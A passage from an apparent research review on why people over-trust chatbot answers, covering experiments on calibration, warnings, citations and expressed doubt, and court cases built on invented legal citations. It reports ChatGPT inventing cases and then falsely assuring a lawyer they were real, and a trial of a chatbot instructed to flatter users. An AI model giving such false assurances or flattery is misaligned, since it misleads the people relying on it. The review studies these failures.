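If people can't tell which answers to check, it may be because right and wrong answers look alike. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information is lost between a model and its reader. They showed 301 Americans answers from three models without search, including errors the models had made themselves, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

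The researchers first measured how confident the models were. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 assigned to each of the letters A to D. For short trivia questions, they had GPT-4o answer, then asked it whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Readers saw only the question and the model's written explanation, not these probabilities.

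Steyvers and colleagues then compared the two sets of confidence ratings with the facts in two ways. One is calibration error. They sorted answers into groups by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − share correct|

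Suppose a reader is 90% confident in 80 answers, of which 56 (70%) are right, and 50% confident in another 20, of which half are right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error was about 0.29. The models' own confidence was much better calibrated, and the researchers call this difference the calibration gap.

The other measure, discrimination, is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers scored only slightly above chance, between 0.59 and 0.60.

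The discrimination result is more convincing than the calibration result. The researchers deliberately picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. A reader who had found chatbots reliable in daily life and gave every answer an 84% chance of being right would have had a calibration error of 0.29 without misreading anything. But poor discrimination can't come from expecting too much of the model overall, because discrimination depends only on which answers a reader trusts more than others.

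In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, in about nine words. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right from wrong. Their discrimination score was about the same with the long explanations (0.54) as with the shortest ones (0.57).

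### Does the lookup picture cause overreliance?

In a direct test, researchers would tell one group that a chatbot finds stored answers and another that it composes them, show both groups the same false answers, and count how many each group accepts. None of the experiments described so far did this. They varied the tool, the colours, the chatbot's answers or the length of an explanation, but didn't try to change people's assumptions about how chatbots work.

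Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this kind of research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A false belief about how chatbots work should reduce scepticism, the first step, by making checking seem unnecessary. But only two of the 18 studies in their table examined scepticism, while six examined verification and all 18 examined reliance.

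Blanchard and colleagues focused mainly on chatbots that organisations offer under their own name, such as a company's customer service assistant or a hospital's medical one. It is most natural to think of these chatbots as looking up their answers, since a customer can reasonably assume that a company's chatbot is reading out the company's rules. The researchers found few direct studies of how people handle these chatbots' errors.

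Two of the ChatGPT users whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed seem to have accepted false answers because they assumed the chatbot looks up stored information. One liked that ChatGPT gives a single answer and "will also inform you if it doesn't have any", and so decided not to check. This person expected ChatGPT to give no answer when it had no record. The other received a false claim about a politician elected in 2021, noted that the date fell within the period ChatGPT's data covered, and concluded "So this must be true", treating the training data as an archive the chatbot could consult. But two people explaining themselves afterwards can't show how common this is, and other interviewees gave quite different reasons, such as the chatbot's past success with their coursework.

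In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to the direct test by varying how the system was described to people. They made three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and one presented them as companions with intentions of their own. In August 2025 the researchers randomly assigned 604 people to watch one of the videos or none.

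Everyone also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Its answers were about 100 words long and cited no sources. The researchers wrote them in advance, mostly or entirely with GPT-4o, and planted errors in half. They also made half of the answers, some right and some wrong, contradict themselves. One stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving there is completely banned.

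People who had watched the machine video were less likely to go along with answers that contradicted themselves. This is evidence that a short account of how a model works can change how much people rely on it, but the result is narrow. An attentive reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, but an answer like "14 March 1771" contains no contradiction to spot. Half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, so relying on them less wasn't always an improvement. No video described a chatbot as looking things up, so the experiment didn't test the effect of believing that it does.

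The machine video didn't make people generally suspicious either. In an earlier study with 470 people, Chen and colleagues found that those who had watched it felt more positive about LLMs than those who had watched no video (5.0 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale) and more confident about using them. Trust in the models' output was highest after the tool video and lowest after the companion video. Presenting a chatbot as a tool may therefore encourage more trust in its answers than presenting it as a companion.

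Yazan and colleagues asked people how well they understood seven terms, including "token", "hallucination" and "large language model". People who rated their understanding higher were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong. To do so, they had to reject the chatbot's answer and then find the right one among the other three. They seem to have done better mainly at the second step. They were not clearly less likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer, and they were no more likely to check. Knowing the vocabulary isn't the same as having an accurate mental model, but if thinking of chatbots as lookup tools were the main cause of overreliance, we would expect a stronger sign of it here.

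The style of the answer is one of the causes with better support. Readers trusted longer explanations more, and a belief that chatbots look up stored facts can't explain this, since a stored fact would be equally reliable at any length. That belief also can't explain an effect of friendliness that Yazan and colleagues found. Half of their participants got a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with this chatbot as with a neutral one, though the statistical evidence is modest and hardly any participants mentioned tone as a reason for trusting the chatbot.

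Wanting to save time is another likely cause. The people choosing cars finished in half the time, and Jacob and colleagues' interviewees repeatedly complained about how much work it was to use Google. But none of these experiments varied how much time people had or how much a mistake would matter to them, so the evidence for this explanation is mostly what people say about themselves.

The third is lack of subject knowledge. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those same questions. Agreeing was reasonable for people who couldn't do better alone, even though it meant accepting many errors. People who rated their own expertise highly were no better at judging the model's answers,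 and in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, those who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested explanations worded to match the model's actual confidence. Readers became better at judging which answers were likely to be right, but their own answers didn't improve, because they had no alternative to the answers they doubted.

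## Records of real use: conversations, clicks and documented failures

OpenAI's records of conversations give the best idea of how often people ask a chatbot for information in ordinary use, where nobody decides in advance which answers will be wrong. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2025), the company and a Harvard economist classified 1.58 million messages, a random sample from more than 1.1 million conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article about the study, reports that 21.3% of messages sought information, compared with 28.3% for practical guidance and 28.1% for writing.

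That share rose from 14% to 24% in about a year, according to *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a summary from United Nations University. The 21.3% is an average over the whole sample, including the earlier months.

By August 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion users, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists information-seeking among the three leading uses. OpenAI also sorts messages into "asking" (the user wants information or clarification), "doing" (the user wants work done) and "expressing" (the user wants neither). Asking is the largest category outside work. These figures leave out most business use, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers only account types that individuals usually manage themselves.

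All of these are shares of messages, not of people. Somebody redrafting a cover letter may send twenty messages, but looking up the botanist's birth date takes only one. The 21.3% is therefore compatible with Pew's survey finding that most chatbot users search for information with them. It also leaves out some requests where a false answer would matter just as much, such as a student's question about how osmosis works. That counts as tutoring, which is classed as practical guidance and makes up about a tenth of all messages.

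### What people click

Browsing records show what people do after an answer appears. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the records of 900 US adults who let an app track their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
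|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew's researchers couldn't see the original results pages, so they ran every search again in April. Some people may therefore have seen a different summary from the one in the data, or no summary at all. The researchers also collected only the first three links in each summary, so the 1% probably leaves out a few clicks.

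*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, published in August 2026, gives the same 18%, 15% and 8% for results pages collected in the same month. It seems to draw on the same panel, so it isn't independent confirmation. It does warn that such data can't establish whether AI Overviews cause people to click less.

These figures are a poor measure of blind trust. About 91 of every 100 visits to a page with a summary led to no click on a result or a cited source, compared with 85 of every 100 visits to a page without one. People usually don't click on a results page, often because it has already given them what they wanted, such as a shop's opening hours, or because they want to reword the search. Pew also counted a new search as not clicking, even if the person was searching again to check the summary.

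Differences in the kind of search may also explain part of the remaining gap of about six visits in 100. AI summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop to reach its website has to click a link, whereas someone who asks what year a film came out may need only the year. Oumi's test suggests that people who take the year from an AI Overview will usually be right. People who click aren't necessarily checking the answer either, and in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, opening more web pages was not associated with better answers.

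The 1% figure is more informative, though it doesn't measure trust. If people open a cited page on about 1% of visits, hardly any will discover the unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found, whatever they believe about how the summary was written.

Searches that produce AI summaries differ from those that don't, but a randomised experiment avoids this problem. In October and November 2024, *The Washington Post* randomly assigned people who searched its site to see either ordinary results or the same results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 of these readers, 10,922 of whom were in the group with AI answers. The two groups differed slightly before they searched, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimates. According to the paper's subtitle, AI search "diversifies collective attention" and raises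 the consumption of shared information. This effect on which news people read doesn't show whether they believed the AI answers or would have noticed a false one.

### How six invented cases reached a judge

People who have to explain a mistake to a judge sometimes describe what they thought a chatbot was, which logs don't record. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline for passengers to sue under a treaty called the Montreal Convention. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused this time limit. Schwartz had about thirty years' experience, mostly in state courts, and his firm's legal research service gave him only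 limited access to federal cases.

So he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used but had heard about from his family and the press. He later testified that he had "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine". Judge P. Kevin Castel quotes this testimony from the hearing transcript in *Mata v. Avianca* and describes what happened at each stage.

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. It produced a general discussion that supported his position but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and in Castel's words "the chatbot complied by making them up". These requests all assumed that such cases existed, but ChatGPT, unlike a legal database, can return a case that no court has decided.

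ChatGPT gave Schwartz summaries and excerpts, not full decisions. He looked for the full text of one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it, though Castel wasn't sure whether this was before the first filing or only before a later one. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the argument filed on March 1 because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca had read it for style but hadn't looked up any of the cases.

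Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz testified that his reaction was "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere". He thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, which is the obvious explanation if a search engine has found a document that nobody else can find. This is much better evidence that he believed ChatGPT looked things up than the remark about a super search engine, because the belief affected how he interpreted a warning.

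In April the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions. They submitted excerpts, which also came from ChatGPT. The *Varghese* excerpt named three real federal judges and gave the docket number of another case. It began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a man's complaint that an airline had refused to let him board. It also cited other cases that didn't exist. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", but the excerpt had most of the features that a hurried reader would look for.

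On May 4 the court ordered LoDuca to explain why it shouldn't punish him. By Schwartz's later account, this was when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that it was, and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. He also asked whether the other cases were fake, and it said they were real. ChatGPT had made up these answers in the same way as it had made up the case, but to someone who thinks of it as a search engine, they look like a second search that confirms the first.

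In May, Schwartz presented this exchange to the court as evidence that ChatGPT had vouched for its work. But in June he said the reply had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT answered without regard for the truth. The screenshots he submitted were undated. Castel counted the change of story as a sign of bad faith.

On June 22, 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name was on an invented opinion. He said the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. He also rejected as "highly dubious" Schwartz's claim that until May he couldn't imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases.

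Schwartz's mistaken belief is a good explanation for the March 1 filing but a poor one for the next two months, when he had reason to suspect a problem from an opponent's brief, two court orders and his own failed search. He was also testifying to avoid punishment, and an honest misunderstanding was probably his best defence.

### Michael Cohen's "super-charged search engine"

Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer who had once worked for Donald Trump, gave a similar explanation later in 2023. That November, he was asking a court to end his supervised release early, and the lawyer David Schwartz was handling the request. Another lawyer, Danya Perry, looked at a draft and suggested citing a few cases in which courts had granted such requests. Cohen got three cases from Google Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, and emailed them to Schwartz with summaries, but none of them existed.

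In *United States of America v. Michael Cohen*, Judge Jesse Furman (2024) quoted Cohen's declaration that he understood Bard "to be a super-charged search engine" and didn't realise it was a generative text service. Furman found this surprising, given how much press attention such tools had received. He noted that Bard displayed a notice that it might give inaccurate information, and he cited an article headlined with Google's own statement that Bard wasn't a search engine. He still accepted that Cohen had thought the cases Bard gave him were real, because it would have been irrational to give his own lawyer fakes that the lawyer, the prosecutors or the court would probably discover.

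Cohen's belief may be less surprising than Furman thought, since most of the non-technical users Zhang and colleagues interviewed that year understood ChatGPT in a similar way.

The fake cases reached the court because of his belief and because nobody checked them before filing. Cohen had no access to Westlaw and assumed that his lawyer, David Schwartz, would check them. Schwartz thought they came from Perry, whose reputation he trusted, so he didn't check them either. The prosecutors replied to the filing without noticing that the cases were fake. Perry tried to verify them and told the court that she couldn't. The fake cases were easy to miss because the point they supported was true, and Perry's own filing cited many real cases for it. Furman called the episode embarrassing but punished nobody.

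Comparing a chatbot to a search engine can also be just a figure of speech. In its plain-language summary of the conversation study, UNU says ChatGPT acts like "a super-powered search engine" when people seek information, presumably without meaning that it retrieves stored answers. The two court cases are stronger evidence because both men acted as if the comparison were literally true. The cases show that believing a chatbot looks up answers can contribute to harm, but they can't show how often this happens.

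### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has kept a public database of such cases since spring 2025. It grew from 87 cases in May 2025 (Cole, *Why do AI models hallucinate*, a newsletter) to 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by Charlotin, includes a case if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material that an AI had invented. An accusation from the other side isn't enough, although he includes some decisions that discuss an unconfirmed allegation of AI use, which he describes as a judgement call. He doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

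About three in five of the cases are from 2026, but the number has fallen during the year.

| 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, to November 23 | 117 |

The last figure covers less than eight weeks, and Charlotin will presumably find more cases from the autumn. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If he is right, fewer invented cases are reaching judges because chatbots invent fewer, and users may understand chatbots no better than before.

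Another possibility is that some of the errors have become harder to spot. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers incidents up to December 2025, lists invented citations as the most common error but also finds many false quotations and misrepresented precedents. A quick database search won't reveal that a real case doesn't support the argument. The incidents involved not only chatbots but also AI products from Westlaw and LexisNexis. Lawyers have much better reason to assume that the Westlaw and LexisNexis products look up cases than Steven Schwartz had to assume it of ChatGPT.

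The database can't be used to calculate a rate, because courts receive many millions of filings a year and nobody knows how many involved a chatbot or how many contain inventions that everyone missed. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected British cases, which reached 100 in October. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) discusses what can and can't be concluded from that number. Lee suspects that there are many more cases, because many lower-court decisions are never published. An invented citation also doesn't show what the person who filed it thought the chatbot was.

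### Invented books and reports

Courts are unusually good at catching invented references because the opposing side has a strong reason to check them. Librarians catch some as well. *Scientific American* reported in December 2025 that, by a Library of Virginia official's estimate, ChatGPT had generated about 15% of the reference questions the library received by email, and that some of them cited books or documents that don't exist. Librarians can rule out a published book fairly quickly, but proving that a single letter was never in an archive is much harder.

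Someone who asks a library for a book that a chatbot invented probably believed the book was real. But they also looked for the source, as careful users are supposed to, and in most cases learned that it did not exist before relying on it.

Large consulting firms have made worse errors. Cole describes an A$439,000 report that Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department in 2025. It cited nonexistent academic papers and attributed invented quotations to a real judge, whose name it misspelled. In May 2026 EY withdrew a report after 16 of its 27 citations turned out to be invented, misattributed or broken. KPMG withdrew one in June after an outside analyst could confirm only 5 of its 45 citations. Links can break simply because they are old, so we can't tell from these counts how many references an AI made up.

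### People who knew the risk

After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison hoped that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers and other professionals against similar mistakes. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that an American judge fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered him to take a three-hour course, and wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse". The judge was ruling on what lawyers ought to know, which doesn't prove that this lawyer knew it.

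A British ruling from October 29, 2026 is harder to interpret. A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, had to decide whether to continue prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did when he was 11. *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that her written reasons referred three times to a decision called *R v J*, which doesn't exist. The boy's lawyers noticed, and she explained that she had meant a real decision from 15 years earlier. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error made no difference to the outcome (see also Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

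The CPS had been warned. *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, reports that the CPS already required a person to check anything an AI produced. The High Court had threatened lawyers with sanctions for misusing AI in June 2025, and in February 2026 the CPS had admitted that another of its lawyers had cited non-existent decisions in an extradition case.

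But the prosecutor may not have known that she was using AI. *The Guardian* understands that the citation came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. If so, she was using a search engine, as she thought, but mistook a model's answer for one of the search results. Knowing that chatbots invent cases does little to protect someone who doesn't realise that a chatbot-like system wrote the text.

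The clearest admission by someone who knew to check AI's answers comes from journalism. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which didn't exist, although most of the authors were real and well known. A freelance writer had compiled it for a company that supplies material to newspapers. He told the news site 404 Media that he sometimes used AI for background and always checked its output, but hadn't this time.

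## Trials of design: warnings, sources and expressed doubt

Michael Cohen thought Bard was a search engine even though it displayed a notice that it might be inaccurate. It isn't clear who is at fault in such cases. Companies may have been clear about their products' limits, and people may simply not read the notices. Or one line of small print may not be enough to counter the effect of a Google-like search box, confidently worded answers and the companies' own descriptions of their products.

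The companies' own pages partly support both views. OpenAI advises people to treat ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source" and warns that it can be highly confident and wrong. The same help page describes search as a tool that "lets ChatGPT look up current or niche information". This is accurate when ChatGPT searches, but a hurried reader could think it describes every answer.

Google displays an explanation of how its AI Overviews work, including their pros and cons, and claims in it that high-quality web results "significantly mitigate" problems such as hallucination. Judging by the accuracy tests, that claim is fair. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested the explanation in an experiment with 4,927 US adults. On average, it did not change how much people trusted an AI answer. But among people who had never used generative AI, it raised trust and made them more willing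 to share the answer with a friend.

Tribunals and courts have held both companies and users responsible for chatbot errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, discussed by Blanchard and colleagues, the airline's chatbot had misled a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Judges have also punished lawyers who filed invented cases without checking them. These rulings settle who is responsible for a mistake but don't explain what caused it.

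Design trials can provide some evidence of why people accept false answers. If similar groups of people accept fewer false answers when one thing on the screen changes, the original screen design was part of the cause.

### Warnings

A warning should make people examine an answer more closely. The risk is that they start to doubt everything, including what is true.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) looked for both effects. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions: a true one, one with a minor falsehood and one with a major falsehood. For example, one true answer gave a colour as "white", the minor falsehood changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the major falsehood changed it to a brilliant neon green that space agencies were keeping secret. Each of 419 people in the United States rated 18 answers for accuracy on a five-point scale.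 About half of them saw this warning, modelled on ChatGPT's, with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of true answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating of minor falsehoods | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating of major falsehoods | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Minor falsehoods that people rated inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
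| Major falsehoods that people rated inaccurate | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered people's belief in false answers without changing their belief in true ones, but the effect was small. For every 100 subtly false answers, people caught six or seven more with the warning and still missed about 68. They were more likely to click "dislike" on false answers, but no less likely to click "like" or "share". A warning also gives people nothing to check an answer against, so someone who remembers that the date "14 March 1771" may be wrong still can't tell from the sentence whether it is.

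Most of the other evidence is less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies they reviewed. In one of these, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who didn't. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, measures that focused on the source of a claim made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

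*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar split in a trial that recruited 2,800 people. Participants used a chatbot to discuss a real dispute they had had with someone, and the chatbot was instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Some saw a banner warning them about flattery. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. The trial was about flattery, not factual error, but one of its banners, "This chatbot is AI, not human", resembles the kind of notice that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires. Such a notice gives people even less reason than a flattery warning does to check a particular answer.

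Warnings probably also lose their effect with repetition. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer like ChatGPT's and acknowledges that the effect may not last in long-term use. In *HILL* (Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues, 2024), nine people tried mock-ups of a more cautious chatbot and picked the features that helped them most. Six picked links to sources and nobody picked the disclaimer. One participant said, "it doesn't help me, I know [...] I have to be careful there".

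The idea that disclaimers backfire has much weaker support. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that a disclaimer can make people overconfident by making the AI seem honest, and some of the 52 participants said something similar. But the disclaimer's position and prominence had no significant effect. People also seem unable to report reliably how much a disclaimer influenced them. Participants who had just read a passage with no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 for the version rated most influential.

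Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A chatbot could carry a similar warning that it is often wrong about dates in the lives of little-known people. A family historian would then at least know which sentence to check.

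### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Links make it cheaper to check an answer, but they can also reassure people who never open them.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of links separately from that of explanations, meaning the supporting detail that chatbots usually add to an answer. They gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions based on books of odd facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from Theta, a fictitious AI that Chen and colleagues also used later, which the researchers made correct half the time. The answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both.

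| What came with the answer | People agreed when Theta was right | People agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. (Bare wrong answers did better than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

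Explanations can still be worth including in a chatbot's answers, even though they make its errors more convincing. When Theta was right half the time, people who saw only links got 53% of the questions right, and people who saw links and explanations got 52%. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, these figures would be 69% and 74%. By this estimate, adding an explanation to the links helps people get more questions right once the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time.

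Participants opened at least one link on 26% of the occasions when Theta supplied them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may be because more careful people were more likely to open links.

The links were also better than many that chatbots supply. All were real and most led to accurate pages, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of finding the error. In AI Overviews, by contrast, Xu and colleagues found that no cited page mentioned most of the unsupported claims, so opening the links would show that a claim lacked support but not whether it was false.

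In Li and Aral's experiment, broken or invented reference links raised people's trust in AI answers as much as valid links did. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even random citations raised trust in a commercial chatbot's answers. Trust was lower when people checked the citations.

Kim and colleagues' own data show both effects, although their results seem to conflict with these. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links lowered agreement from 78% to 68%. But it also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, and their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9. So links can make a wrong answer look better supported while helping some people to reject it. Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, which could have captured only the first effect.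 The London students who trusted Copilot's links without opening them seem to have benefited little from the second.

Links may also strengthen the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers. Before their experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine treated its explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. One thought a citation implied "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". That assumption would have been false in the experiment, because the researchers took Theta's explanations from ChatGPT and its links from Perplexity. The links still reduced overreliance, so a design can protect people from false answers without correcting their idea of where the answers come from.

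Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may just have been easier. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This seems worth trying, though it wouldn't help with an invented birth date in an otherwise consistent paragraph.

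### Search results beside the answer

A chatbot could also show ordinary search results next to its answer, so that checking takes no extra effort. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this with 560 people in the United States in *Catch Me if You Search*. Each person rated nine answers written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Three answers were true, three had a minor falsehood and three had a major one. Some people saw only the answers. Others also saw screenshots of Google's top three results for the question. The rest got a search bar with an editable query already typed in, and had to run the search and upload a screenshot of what they found.

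| Average rating out of 5 | Answer only | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of true answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of minor falsehoods | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy of major falsehoods | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Overall opinion of the model | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Both versions made people more doubtful of false answers by about the same amount, but only people who ran their own search became more confident in true ones. Nahar and colleagues found that the two sets of search results were equally good, and they suspect that people discount evidence an AI presents for its own answers. A simpler explanation is that people who ran a search could open and read the pages, while the others had only a screenshot.

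The improvement came under good conditions. About 91% of the search results included a correct answer, and the people with a search bar had to use it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where sources conflicted and checking was optional, people who checked did no better. Even in Nahar and colleagues' trial, minor falsehoods were rated above the midpoint of the scale on average.

A much smaller trial suggests that search results can lead people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, asked 15 young people, mostly from technical fields, to judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease, first without help and then with ten Google results beside each answer. With the results, the share of right answers they accepted rose from 70% to 77%. But ChatGPT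 got two questions wrong, and the average number of these wrong answers that people accepted rose from 1.0 to 1.5. That increase just missed statistical significance, and two questions are too few to support a firm conclusion. One of the two was whether tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease. The search results linked tremor to Parkinson's disease but didn't plainly rule it out for Alzheimer's. The average time people spent on each question also rose, from 39 seconds without the results to 82 with them.

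### Expressed doubt

A model's answer can also include a warning, such as "I'm not sure, but", when it might be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, tested this by asking 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers presented as coming from a fictitious AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were right. In one group, half of the answers opened with first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but it seems"). In another, half opened with impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The third group saw answers with no expressed doubt, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could use the web.

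First-person doubt reduced agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct final answers from 64% to 73%. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The group with no AI did at least as well as any other, with 74% correct, and took less time than the group that saw no doubt. The AI was wrong half the time, so this isn't surprising, but it shows that the doubt only offset errors the AI had caused.

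The researchers attached the doubt to answers at random, so it did not indicate which ones were wrong. Within the first-person group, it raised people's accuracy by about eight percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about three when the AI was right. If those estimates hold elsewhere, random doubt lowers overall accuracy once a chatbot is right more than about three-quarters of the time. Today's chatbots are right much more often than that on everyday questions, so they would need to express doubt mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

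The way a model words its confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people used a model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up themselves. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The percentages are nearly all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But the gap between 4% and 96% is large, and a model whose phrasing doesn't match how likely it is to be right will seriously mislead people.

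Models have not been good at choosing words to express their confidence. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the confidence models expressed in words poorly matched how often they were right. Kalai and colleagues found that leading models of early 2026 answered far too often when points were deducted for errors. Researchers were still studying whether a model can reliably put its own confidence into words in May 2026, when *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) appeared. Better wording may not be enough for users. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's confidence, readers got better at judging its answers, but their own answers did not improve.

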